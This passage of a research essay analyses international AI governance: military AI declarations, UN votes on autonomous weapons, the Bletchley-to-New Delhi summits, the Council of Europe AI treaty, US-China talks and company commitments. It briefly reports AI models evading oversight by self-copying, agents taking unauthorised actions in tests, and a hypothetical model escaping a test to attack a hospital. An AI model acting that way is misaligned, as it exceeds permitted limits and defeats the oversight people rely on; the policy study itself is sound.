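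The Hague text asked for little. Endorsers promised "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" and agreed to share good practices, and Kahn notes that it introduced no substantial new measures. China endorsed it but recommended working through the United Nations, as South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported. (A Reuters article from 2026 leaves China out of the 2023 endorsers, but Reuters reports from 2023 and 2024 include it, so the later article is probably wrong.)

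Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that officials at the Seoul summit described the new text as more action-oriented and that China declined to endorse it. The number of endorsers hardly changed, so the more specific wording seems to have put off few governments at that stage.

Support fell sharply at the A Coruña summit in Spain, where only 35 of the 85 attending countries endorsed the text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, counted 40. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names. Ten governments endorsed the text after the summit, which is a reason not to treat a country's absence from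 the first day's list as refusal.

The text had 20 principles, including clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It also included a request for governments to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". A Reuters report published by Dawn included two explanations for the low turnout. Delegates said uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to endorse anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones to accept them.

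These explanations are hard to separate, because the text became more specific at the same time as the politics changed. For the United States, a change of government seems to have mattered more than the details of any text. It had endorsed the Seoul text, and in 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In November 2025, under a new president, it voted against a similar resolution, which a committee approved by 166 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

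Even the A Coruña text avoided some of the harder subjects. RSIS finds that it includes two of the five main recommendations from a commission of experts set up through the summits. It leaves out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help governments build their skills.

### What a vote for talks is worth

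Far more states have voted in support of the campaign for binding rules than have endorsed any of the declarations. Since 2023 Austria has led an annual General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the alliance's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

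The full General Assembly usually votes again a few weeks later. It passed the first resolution by 152 votes to 4 and the second by 166 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) and *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Totals differ by a dozen between the two stages partly because some delegations miss a vote, so small changes from year to year don't indicate a change in support.

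None of the first three resolutions called for treaty negotiations to start. The first requested a report from the UN secretary-general on states' views. The second arranged two days of informal consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that a few heavily armed states had insisted on narrowing that resolution. The third called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

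A yes vote on such a resolution is much weaker evidence than a signature, since the government has not seen a treaty or promised to join one. The United States and Germany both voted for the first resolution, while China, Iran and Israel abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Three years later, Germany was ready to negotiate, but the United States was a leading opponent of negotiations.

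The votes overstate support for a treaty. In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's latest count. By that count, at most about 60 per cent of the 163 governments that voted for the resolution in October had publicly backed a binding instrument, and at least 65 had not. In the nuclear case, 67 per cent of the states that voted for the finished treaty went on to sign it. A vote for talks on autonomous weapons should predict signature less well, because the terms are still unknown.

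### What the governments want

All sides agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those laws are enough. Russia and the United States argue that no new binding rules are needed. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines, and that nobody may be accountable when a machine makes the wrong choice. To address this concern, the expert group's draft would require "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March 2026.

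The two main opponents, the United States and Russia, want somewhat different things. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States favoured voluntary norms at the November 2026 conference. Russia raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a Geneva philanthropic group that also lists India and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations.

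China's position is less clear. It abstained in 2023, is missing from that list of key opponents, and has said that the United Nations is the right place for the subject. It has also declined every declaration on military AI since the mild one at The Hague. Those refusals may not mean that it opposes all rules, since it rejected the anti-satellite pledge while asking for a treaty on weapons in space. But its abstention does not show that it would accept a treaty here.

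France and Germany were among 42 states that told the expert group in September 2025 that its draft was ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, and the campaign group Article 36 complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. By November the number of states had risen to 46, according to Elizabeth Minor, writing for Stop Killer Robots. All three countries had endorsed the Political Declaration and later endorsed the A Coruña text, so those endorsements would not have helped an observer distinguish Britain's position from that of France and Germany.

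The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls the draft a "sufficient basis" for the group's work and refers to "an instrument" without calling it binding. It does cite the example of the convention's existing protocols, which are binding. Some of the 42 may have wanted a treaty, and others may have accepted this wording because it left open whether the instrument would be binding.

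Seven states led the push for a binding protocol at the 2026 conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

### The mandate of November 2026

In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the group's report as significantly watered down, although a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

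The parties agreed on 21 November that the group should spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The parties will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

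Article 36 had predicted a similar outcome a year earlier. It thought Russia, the United States or others would probably veto a move to negotiations or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

The mandate keeps binding rules possible, but states that oppose them can block them in 2028, so both supporters and opponents of such rules had reasons to accept it.

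Supporters could also act without consensus. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that a majority of the parties could call a conference open to every state, and urged willing states to go ahead if others refused. Unlike supporters of the landmine ban, supporters of binding rules have so far stayed in the convention.

### Whether endorsers support a treaty

If declarations lead governments towards binding law, endorsers should be more likely than other states to work for a treaty. They should be less likely to do so if governments use declarations instead of a treaty. Published lists of supporting states allow a rough test.

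The best-documented list of endorsers is the State Department's from November 2023, which names 46 states, 45 of them UN members (Kosovo is not). The sponsors of the annual resolution on autonomous weapons are a reasonable proxy for its active supporters, since sponsoring a text takes more commitment than voting for it. Stop Killer Robots published the sponsors' names each year, most recently in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

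| Later act | 45 endorsers of the Political Declaration | 148 other UN members | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored the 2023 resolution (a report on states' views) | 19 (42%) | 24 (16%) | 2.5 |
| Sponsored the 2024 resolution (consultations in New York) | 8 (18%) | 18 (12%) | 1.4 |
| Sponsored the 2025 resolution (elements for future negotiation) | 6 (13%) | 24 (16%) | 0.8 |
| Endorsed the A Coruña text, 2026 | 34 (76%) | 11 (7%) | 10.2 |

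(The first row is not strictly later, because states sponsored the 2023 resolution within weeks of endorsing the declaration. The count leaves out Palestine, an observer state that sponsored in 2024 and 2025. As in the earlier tables, the likelihood ratio compares the share of endorsers among sponsors with their share among all other states. For 2023 that is 19 of 43 against 26 of 150, or 2.5, and for 2024 it is 8 of 26 against 37 of 167, or 1.4.)

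Endorsing one declaration predicted endorsing another very well. It predicted sponsorship of the resolutions less and less well, and by 2025 it made no practical difference to sponsorship. Only six endorsers were sponsors that year (Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Malta and San Marino), so two more would have moved the ratio from 0.8 to 1.1.

The number of sponsors that had endorsed the declaration fell from 19 in 2023 to 6 in 2025, while the number that had not was the same in both years. Most of the fall came in 2024, when the resolution only arranged consultations, so the mention of negotiations in 2025 cannot explain it, even though the overall change is consistent with many endorsers being happy to support a discussion but less keen on a treaty. Some governments may have preferred to keep the subject in Geneva.

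Counting sponsors also misses some supporters. Germany sponsored only the 2023 resolution and France sponsored none of the three, yet both were among the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025. Checking endorsers against the names of those 42, or of the 98 in the campaign's latest tally, would be a better test and could well give a higher rate for endorsers than the table does.

The Political Declaration attracted both governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted to avoid one. At least five of the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol endorsed the declaration: Austria, Belgium and Ireland by November 2023, and New Zealand and Panama later. So did two of the four states named as key opponents of negotiations, Israel and the United States.

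The A Coruña text separated the same leaders and opponents a little better. Four of the seven leaders (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) endorsed it and none of the four opponents did, but eleven states are too few to rely on. The United States refused the text while it was retreating from AI agreements in general, so its absence may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

For most governments, endorsing a declaration was neither a sign that they were working for a treaty nor a substitute for doing so. For the United States it did serve as a substitute, since American officials promoted voluntary norms while opposing binding ones. A state's statements to the expert group are a better guide than its endorsements to whether it will support a protocol in 2028.

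### Little evidence of changed practice

Endorsers of the Political Declaration promised to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out, but each government can decide what is appropriate. Under the declaration, military AI should also be auditable, but only by a state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks add that the drafters did not intend to allow outside checks.

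The follow-up was active at first. The March 2024 meeting brought 161 participants from 60 countries to Maryland, and endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that preparing for the meeting had usefully forced governments to work out which of their agencies dealt with military AI. The Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop said that allies were using the Defense Department's materials on responsible AI.

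These descriptions come from the organisers and concern meetings and materials. No published study appears to compare endorsers' military doctrine, purchases or legal reviews of weapons before and after they endorsed. In January 2024, Kahn listed a way to measure progress among the things the declaration still needed.

The American case suggests screening, because the United States adopted its policies before it joined the declaration. If a government adopted such policies only after joining, a researcher would need to check whether similar governments outside the declaration did the same before crediting the declaration. This comparison is harder for NATO members, which had already accepted the alliance's own principles on military AI in 2021.

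Breaches would also be hard to establish. Israel and Ukraine endorsed the declaration. Ukraine has experimented with AI-guided attack drones, and Israel has used AI to help choose targets. Neither practice is a breach in itself, because the declaration allows AI in weapons and calls for trained personnel, testing and appropriate care. Showing that a government had fallen short would require its training records and test results, which armed forces do not publish.

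### The statement by Trump and Xi

In November 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

The scope of the promise is unclear even in that report, which refers in one place to major military strikes and in another to major military decisions. Neither phrase specifies what counts as major. A drone that autonomously attacks a single vehicle might fall outside the promise, although the Geneva talks are about exactly this kind of weapon.

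Keeping a human involved could also mean several things. If software proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each in ten seconds, a human has made every decision but has had no time to check any of the targets. The promise might instead require a person to examine the evidence for each target, or only to authorise the operation and be able to stop it. These requirements would place very different demands on an army, and the two governments have not said which they mean or how either could verify what the other does.

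The statement still matters because China and the United States both endorsed it. They had not endorsed the same text on military AI since The Hague in 2023, and both had declined the A Coruña text nine months earlier. Joint promises of restraint by the main rivals on nuclear weapons in orbit and on nuclear tests each led to an agreed treaty within about four years, but those promises were much clearer about what they ruled out.

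Their recent votes are less encouraging. In 2025 the General Assembly considered a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep ultimate human control over the use of these weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state, including China and the United States, voted against it or abstained, though some may have objected to other parts of the resolution.

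### Preparing for a treaty or putting it off

Kahn argues that declarations help prepare governments for later treaties. She regards the Political Declaration as a confidence-building measure, like those that helped rivals avoid accidental war during the Cold War. Open skies proposals, the Washington-Moscow hotline, an agreement on incidents at sea and advance notice of troop movements each addressed part of that danger, and she argues that they worked because they reinforced one another. Declarations on military AI could similarly reinforce a later treaty by getting governments used to testing, training and human responsibility, which any treaty would also need to address.

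Some evidence supports this view. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the General Assembly resolutions on military AI, which brought their ideas to states that had never attended a summit. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the American declaration was not an attempt to bypass the Geneva talks, but that disagreement there should not prevent progress elsewhere.

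The Cold War measures Kahn cites, though, reduced misunderstandings between states that kept their weapons. They suggest that declarations can make military AI less dangerous, but they don't show that governments will go on to ban or restrict anything, which is what treaty campaigners need to establish.

The argument that declarations delay a treaty is based partly on events in the Netherlands, where parliament asked for work on a treaty and the government organised a summit that produced a call to action. A declaration lets a government show concern while committing to little, and it gives opponents of a treaty something to offer in its place. Critics said in 2023 that the Hague text failed to deal with AI-guided drones. Meanwhile, the weapons have reached the battlefield, and restricting them becomes harder once armies depend on them.

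The timing counts against the strongest version of this argument. States had discussed autonomous weapons for about ten years before the first of these declarations and had made little progress. The consensus rule and the opposition of major military powers are enough to explain the delay. The seven states leading the push for a protocol kept pushing after most of them endorsed the American text, and the experts' draft advanced during the same years as the summits.

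The risk of delay is now greater because the November 2026 mandate allows two results, one of which is a non-binding framework. Opponents of a treaty can hold out for that framework until 2028, and governments that have endorsed several declarations may find another easy to accept. The 98 states that support a binding instrument would then have to choose between the framework and a treaty without the main military powers.

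## Government declarations on frontier AI and the first AI treaty

Since 2023, governments have also endorsed four declarations on civilian AI, at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The first was mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature, so readers can check whether the early endorsers later signed it.

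### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it, as did the European Union. They agreed to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies in response. The only date they set was for another meeting in 2024.

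A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with several AI companies to work together on testing new models, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced separate texts for leaders and for ministers. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but not the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. (New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later that year.)

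The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific than the governments' declaration at Bletchley. It described two severe risks. A model could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to share data for testing models, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

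At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain and the United States refused to endorse it, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration.

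| Summit | Endorsing countries | China | United Kingdom | United States | Promises about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identify risks together, develop national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | No | Yes | Yes | Work on risk thresholds, share testing data |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 on the day | Yes | No | No | Few, with more on access and sustainability |
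| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specific |

### Wider support and weaker wording

The New Delhi declaration has more than three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley one, but they agreed to do much less. The word "risk" appears 17 times in the Bletchley text and never in the New Delhi text, where "voluntary" appears ten times. The New Delhi endorsers mostly "take note" of projects that others have started, such as a shared library of tools for making AI trustworthy. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

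Of Bletchley's 28 countries, 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, even though it left out their earlier warning about catastrophic harm. They may still have been worried about such harm, since a government can endorse a text about access to AI without changing its mind about the dangers.

Wider support explains at most part of the weaker wording. Seoul's text was more demanding than Bletchley's and had almost as many endorsers, although it lost China. Later hosts also changed the summits' focus. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) describe how France added subjects such as culture and the future of work, and warn that a wider agenda could draw the summits into broader disputes. India then built its summit around development and access. These choices would have attracted more countries and left less room for frontier risks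 even if nobody had deliberately weakened the text. The American government also changed in the same period, and four declarations are too few to separate these causes.

A long list of signatories can also mislead readers about how many governments are doing the work. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international efforts on AI.

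The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The list of endorsers alone does not distinguish a government that wanted less regulation from one that said it wanted more detail on governance.

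### Who signed the treaty

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty available for this test, but it covers a different subject. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention's aim as making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how powerful a model may be or require a licence to train one, and it exempts national defence.

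Governments can choose how strictly to apply the convention to companies. In the declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, Norway says it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The EU will use its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, three months before it signed the convention, so the treaty mostly confirms rules the EU already had.

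By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, so it binds nobody yet.

Seven of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (25 per cent) signed the treaty in their own name: Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 169 other states, 13 signed (8 per cent). The likelihood ratio, calculated as for the weapons treaties, is about 3. The EU's signature covers six more Bletchley countries, at least on matters within the EU's powers: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. If all 27 EU members are counted as covered, the totals rise to 13 of the 28 Bletchley countries and 34 of the 169 other states, and the ratio is about 2.8.

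Most of this apparent link comes from the rules on who may sign. Until the convention enters into force, only the EU, the 46 Council of Europe members and the 11 other states that helped negotiate it can sign. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that five of the 11 were Latin American and none came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or the East Asian mainland. China, India, Kenya and ten other Bletchley countries therefore could not sign.

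| | Bletchley countries that signed | Other states that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | 3 of 4 | 12 of 15 |
| Other states that helped negotiate (11) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Both groups together (30) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| EU members, covered by the EU's signature (27) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 |
| States that could not yet sign (140) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 127 |

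Among the 30 eligible states outside the EU, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Even that figure is fragile, because it would rise to about 3.4 if Australia, which was at Bletchley and helped negotiate the treaty, signed. Nearly all the Council of Europe members in the first row signed the treaty whether or not they had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, much as the like-minded states did in the invented example of pure screening.

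Among the 11 other negotiating states, the five that had signed the Bletchley Declaration signed the treaty more often than the rest. Those five were Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, all rich countries with substantial technology industries. Of the other six, the Holy See and five Latin American states, only Uruguay signed. Wealth, legal capacity or closeness to Europe could explain the gap as well as the declaration could.

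Absence from Bletchley also reveals little about a government's views, because Britain invited only certain countries. Of the 13 treaty signatories that were not there, 12 are Council of Europe members such as Andorra, Iceland and Moldova, and none of them trains frontier models. Their signatures show support for the Council of Europe's approach to human rights, but they are little help in predicting who would accept limits on frontier AI, which would mainly restrict companies in China and the United States.

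The New Delhi list separates the convention's signatories from other states even less well. It includes 12 of the 20 states that signed the convention (60%) and 78 of the 177 that did not (44%), a ratio of about 1.4 between the two rates. This is only an association, since 18 of the 20 had signed the convention before the New Delhi summit.

### When the government changes

President Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and signed the convention on 5 September 2024, two months before the presidential election. President Trump took office in January 2025, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, and refused to sign the Paris text three weeks later. The American signature on the convention remains on the official list.

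A forecaster could have allowed for this in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government that signs a treaty has a 60 per cent chance of ratifying it, that a rival government would have a 5 per cent chance, and that each is equally likely to be in power when the decision comes. The chance of ratification is then about 33 per cent (half of 60 plus half of 5). If the rival wins, it drops to 5 per cent, even though the list of signatories is the same. A signature shortly before a close election should therefore count for less in a forecast of ratification.

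Counting the United States, which signed, as a non-signatory would lower the likelihood ratio among the 30 eligible states from 1.8 to about 1.2.

Trump's own record is a better guide to current American policy. His administration endorsed the New Delhi text, which is full of voluntary projects, and in November 2026 he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. These positions are consistent because the projects are voluntary. The text had changed since 2023 as much as the government had, so the endorsement did not mark a return to the policy of that year.

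A change of government does not always reverse a country's position. Britain's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 signed the convention two months later. Labour also went further than its predecessor by promising a law on the most advanced AI, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had not yet delivered one. Britain still lacked the promised law even though its government supported the policy.

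### Institutes, tests and a scientific report

Governments kept several practical promises from the first two summits. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test frontier models. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between such institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). An international network followed in November 2024, and around the same time the British and American institutes began jointly testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

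The scientific report also appeared on time. An international panel published an interim version before Seoul and the full report in January 2025, just before Paris, as ministers had hoped. A second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

Ministers had wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit, but governments announced no agreed thresholds there. Setting them would have required governments to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, which was harder and more contentious than funding research.

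The declarations probably only partly explain why governments set up AI safety institutes. The British prime minister announced Britain's a week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own on the first day, so neither resulted from the finished text. Preparing for the summit may still have sped up both decisions. The declarations are more likely to have influenced the later institutes in Canada, Japan and South Korea, but these countries work closely with Britain and the United States and might have copied them anyway.

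The institutes still exist, but political support for the word "safety" has faded. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute still publishes awkward findings. According to Schwab and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten test runs.

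Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their models evaluated.

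The study does not compare endorsers with other countries, so it cannot show whether the summits had any effect. It does show that attendance is a poor guide to lawmaking. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several of the richest democracies. Yet Brazil is missing from the Seoul ministers' text, and Nigeria is missing from the New Delhi text.

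### Direct talks between China and the United States

Most frontier models come from China and the United States, so both countries are pivotal to any limit on frontier AI. Both endorsed the summit texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, but they did not both endorse the more specific one at Seoul. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no agreement.

Contacts between the US and China became more concrete in September 2026, when economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The newsletter writer Prompt Guy (2026) reports in *US & China Just Agreed On Something* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could affect national security.

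Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The next day, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. They also planned a November meeting on AI called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

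The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and how soon a government has to report one. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a hospital in Shanghai, the case for a call would be obvious. If it attacked a server in Ohio and engineers stopped it within an hour, Washington might prefer to say nothing. Reporting the Ohio attack would be more embarrassing, but it would also be more useful as a warning, because the same fault could appear in Chinese models.

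Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they made their statement on military AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. On the same day, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

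The United States and China are still competing over the technology itself. The United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) quotes analysts who expect the new limits to strain relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

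An incident channel doesn't restrict any model and costs little to set up, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that either government would accept a treaty. It would be stronger evidence if a government used the channel to tell its main rival about a failure at a domestic company.

### Whether such steps lead to binding limits

In a memo, Velasco and colleagues argue that governments should build on the AI summits. Regular meetings gave governments deadlines, and at Seoul they got companies to promise to present risk-management plans at the Paris summit. The EU then drew on earlier summit commitments in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind staff helped write the memo and summit organisers contributed to it, so it is partly an insiders' view. It also predates the Paris summit, where the process lost much of the momentum the writers hoped to preserve.

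In practice, any binding limit would need people who can measure what a model can do, and the institutes are training them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO members that caps the computing power used to train a model. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when governments could safely raise the cap. The institutes and the scientific report already supply some of the tests and shared evidence that such an organisation would need.

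Finke's scenario also makes a treaty more like a declaration. He assumes that no member could shut down another's computers, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Members could also leave, and he suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If compliance depends that much on reputation, whether China and the United States keep smaller promises now could show whether reputation is enough.

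The opposing argument, which critics make about military AI, is that such steps replace binding rules. Here the substitutes would be institutes without powers, a report that obliges nobody to act and an annual summit. The New Delhi text makes this worry more credible, because governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 could endorse it without mentioning that risk.

However, declarations could have displaced a binding limit only if governments were willing to agree to one. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. They also cite a Chatham House study that predicts serious coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If these writers are right, the summits did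 not prevent a treaty on frontier AI, because none was achievable, and the institutions the summits created could be useful later.

Displacement is more plausible inside individual countries. Britain's government promised an AI law but had not passed one by 2025, although the country had a respected testing institute and a reputation for leadership on AI safety. The institute may have made the law seem less urgent. But Ritchie and colleagues write that the government also wanted AI to drive economic growth, which could have delayed the law even if no summit had been held.

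## AI companies' voluntary commitments and the laws that followed

Governments wrote the summit declarations, but they also asked AI companies for promises because companies build the models. Seven companies endorsed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen endorsed a different set at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Companies cannot ratify treaties. They can support a proposed law, lobby against it or stay quiet, but if it passes, it binds all the companies it covers, whether or not they supported it. Their closest equivalent to ratifying is accepting an official code that helps them comply with a law, which the European Union now offers. Companies can also go back on a promise more easily than most governments can leave a treaty, because their managers can rewrite a policy without consulting a parliament. But the government that receives a promise can often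 replace it with a law. In the White House text, the companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed them in July 2023, eight others followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

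The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 if they did not. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

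One indicator covers whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic scored 1 because its safety policy mentions such a programme. Amazon scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one for its Nova models. Amazon runs a large cloud business and may well watch for such theft, but it had not said so publicly.

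The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
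| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

(The table combines two versions of the study. The longer one gives 23 per cent for weight security and 53 per cent overall. The difference comes almost entirely from Palantir, which has full marks for security in the longer version's table but appears in its text among 11 companies with none.)

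The high score for watermarks is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points this way. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but that promise had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' terms, because the companies had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

The study measures what companies disclosed, which is only a rough guide to what they did. A score of 0 does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves.

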